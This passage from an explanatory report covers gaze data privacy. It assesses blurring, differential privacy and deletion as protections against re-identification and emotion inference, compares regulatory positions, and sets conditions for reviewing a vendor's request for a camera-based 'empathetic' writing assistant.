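For a system that checks whether people are who they claim to be, the equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where it accepts the wrong person as often as it rejects the right one. The last column shows usefulness, measured as a model's average error in predicting where the eyes will point 60 milliseconds later.

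With high noise, the recogniser identified about 11 of the 105 people instead of 86. This was a demanding test because Aziz and Komogortsev retrained the recogniser on the altered data each time. Predictions also improved on average, getting better when the eyes jumped quickly but slightly worse when they were still.

The method has drawbacks that this average doesn't reflect. It blurs small saccades and short fixations, and it leaves the timing of eye movements unchanged, so measures such as reaction time may still identify people. Aziz and Komogortsev didn't test how the method affects emotion recognition. The blurring would probably make a system like EmoGaze less accurate, but the altered recording keeps the overall pattern of where and when the eyes move, which may be enough for a model like GLASS.

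Protecting gaze achieves little if another sensor reveals the same information. In their 2024 experiment with 38 people, Aziz and Komogortsev smoothed the gaze data, which cut the identification rate from 62.5% to 10%. Adding unprotected head positions raised the rate to 70%. Head motion may also reveal emotion when gaze is protected, since it predicted emotion better than gaze did in the experiment by Jammot and colleagues. A laptop assistant that blurs the man's gaze loses very little information about his emotions if it still analyses his face and words.

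**Differential privacy.** This is a mathematical guarantee about results calculated from many people's data. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's data. A method M satisfies the guarantee if, for every set of possible results S,

P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S]

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. With ε at 0.1, one person's data can make any result at most 1.11 times as likely, so the result reveals little about that person. With ε at 1, the factor is 2.7. The method gets this protection by adding noise, and a smaller ε needs more of it.

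Pooling data does not provide this guarantee by itself, as *Differential Privacy for Eye-Tracking Data* (2019) shows for heat maps of where a group looked. Someone who knew everyone else's data could subtract it and recover the last person's. Repeated releases also weaken the guarantee because their ε values can add up, so ten releases at 0.1 each may amount to an ε of 1. In eye data, each sample also closely resembles the one before, and *Secure Storage and Privacy-Preserving Scanpath Comparison via Garbled Circuits in Eye Tracking* (2026) notes that such correlations make differential privacy vulnerable.

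Differential privacy suits a research database, where *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy* (2018) has a trusted curator add noise before release. It works badly for an assistant, which has to respond to one person, because noise that makes a report about that person useless to a lender also makes it useless for offering help. If the man's laptop reported either "distressed" or "calm", it would have to deliberately send the wrong answer 27% of the time to reach an ε of 1, on top of the errors in the estimate itself.

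**Deletion.** A company that deletes recordings can't run a better model on them later or build up a long record of one person. More data makes people much easier to identify. David-John and colleagues identified 47% of their 18 participants using recordings from eight pictures, and 85% using 50. *The Language of Looking* (2026) recommends limiting how long researchers keep gaze data, even after they have reduced it to coarse categories.

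Deletion can't undo what an app has already done with the data. A vendor may also delete the video but keep the label "user distressed" or a model trained on the recordings, and users have no practical way to check.

### How strict the rules should be

In a joint opinion on the EU's draft AI Act in June 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called using AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and wanted it banned, except for certain health and research uses with safeguards. The final Act bans much less. The weaknesses of consent support a general ban, which would protect people who don't read notices or can't judge what their eyes reveal. It would also spare regulators from proving what a company did with each emotion estimate. But it wouldn't cover an assistant that learned to exploit eye data without estimating emotion.

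Bozkir and colleagues favour allowing gaze data to be used with specific consent. Someone could agree to log in by gaze without also agreeing to inferences about sexual preference or to targeted advertising. Inferences would stay off until the user turned them on, and companies would have to explain how likely each one is, not just that it is possible. This respects people who want the feature, but it could become unmanageable, because a separate switch for every combination of the 11 inferences and six recipients in their survey would mean 66 switches. Bozkir and colleagues also accept that companies may not offer such choices without legal or economic incentives, and that relying on users alone is unrealistic.

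People who want looser limits on eye tracking for accessibility, mental health care and driver safety argue that restrictions could keep it from people it would help. Someone who can't move their hands may need to type with their eyes. A warning may save a drowsy driver who would never have turned the system on, and a change in a patient's eyes might prompt help that the patient would not have asked for. Hindennach and colleagues list driver monitoring, medical diagnosis and assistive technology among the existing uses of eye tracking.

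These positions conflict less than they seem to. Typing by gaze and detecting drowsiness don't require an emotion estimate, so a ban on inferring emotion could allow both. The positions conflict mainly over mental health apps used outside clinics. The strong results for depression came from a clinic, not from phones in daily life. They support an exception for tested medical tools but are a poor argument for exempting every wellbeing app.

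### Reviewing a request to "respond with empathy"

If a vendor wants its writing assistant to use the laptop camera to "respond with empathy", the reviewer should first ask what the camera adds. Gaze adds almost nothing to a good estimate of valence from the user's words, and the assistant could ask the user whether they would like a simpler explanation. If the vendor can't show that users get better help with the camera than without it, the reviewer should refuse the request. If it can, the reviewer should set five conditions.

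**Emotion estimation should be off by default and have its own switch.** Permission to use the camera for video calls shouldn't count, because someone who wants to be seen may not want software to estimate their mood. The assistant must help with the letter equally well if the man refuses, or he isn't really free to say no. It should also stop estimating when a second face appears, since the flatmate hasn't agreed. This only partly protects the flatmate, because the software has to film them to notice them.

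**Stated purpose.** A notice that says the assistant will "respond with empathy" describes a benefit but doesn't tell users that the system infers their emotions. A better notice would say: "The camera will estimate whether you seem upset. If so, the assistant will offer a simpler explanation. It is often wrong." The vendor should replace the last sentence with its measured error rate. Plain wording matters because people in the survey became more comfortable whenever a use sounded beneficial.

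**The vendor shouldn't use the estimate for sales or to keep people in the chat.** If one language model does everything, an estimate in its input can affect every part of its reply. That makes it hard to enforce a promise not to use the estimate to time a loan offer or a plea to stay. The safest design has no offers, sponsored suggestions or attempts to prolong the chat while the feature is on. The vendor also shouldn't use the eye data to train the assistant to sell or to prolong conversations.

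**No storage.** The laptop should discard each picture immediately and each estimate after the reply, so that nobody can reanalyse them later or combine months of them. The vendor also has to check the chat history, because if the assistant writes "You seem upset", the saved conversation contains the estimate. The man would lose personal calibration between sessions unless he separately chose to keep it on his own laptop.

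**Outside testing.** Independent testers should check written promises, because apps' data transmissions often failed to match their policies. They should record what the laptop sends with the feature on and off, and check whether a model trained on that data can recover emotion. Of the 50 papers on protections in the review by Ibragimov and colleagues, 26 tested only attackers who didn't know the data had been altered, which can make a protection look stronger than it is. The testers should also measure errors on new users and run the manipulation test described earlier, in which some users get another person's eye data. They should repeat the tests after major updates, because a new model may infer more from the same camera.

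The reviewer should reject the request as written because it doesn't specify an inference or limit its use. A revised request that met all five conditions could be tested in a small trial against a version without the camera. If users with the camera didn't get better help, the vendor should remove the feature.
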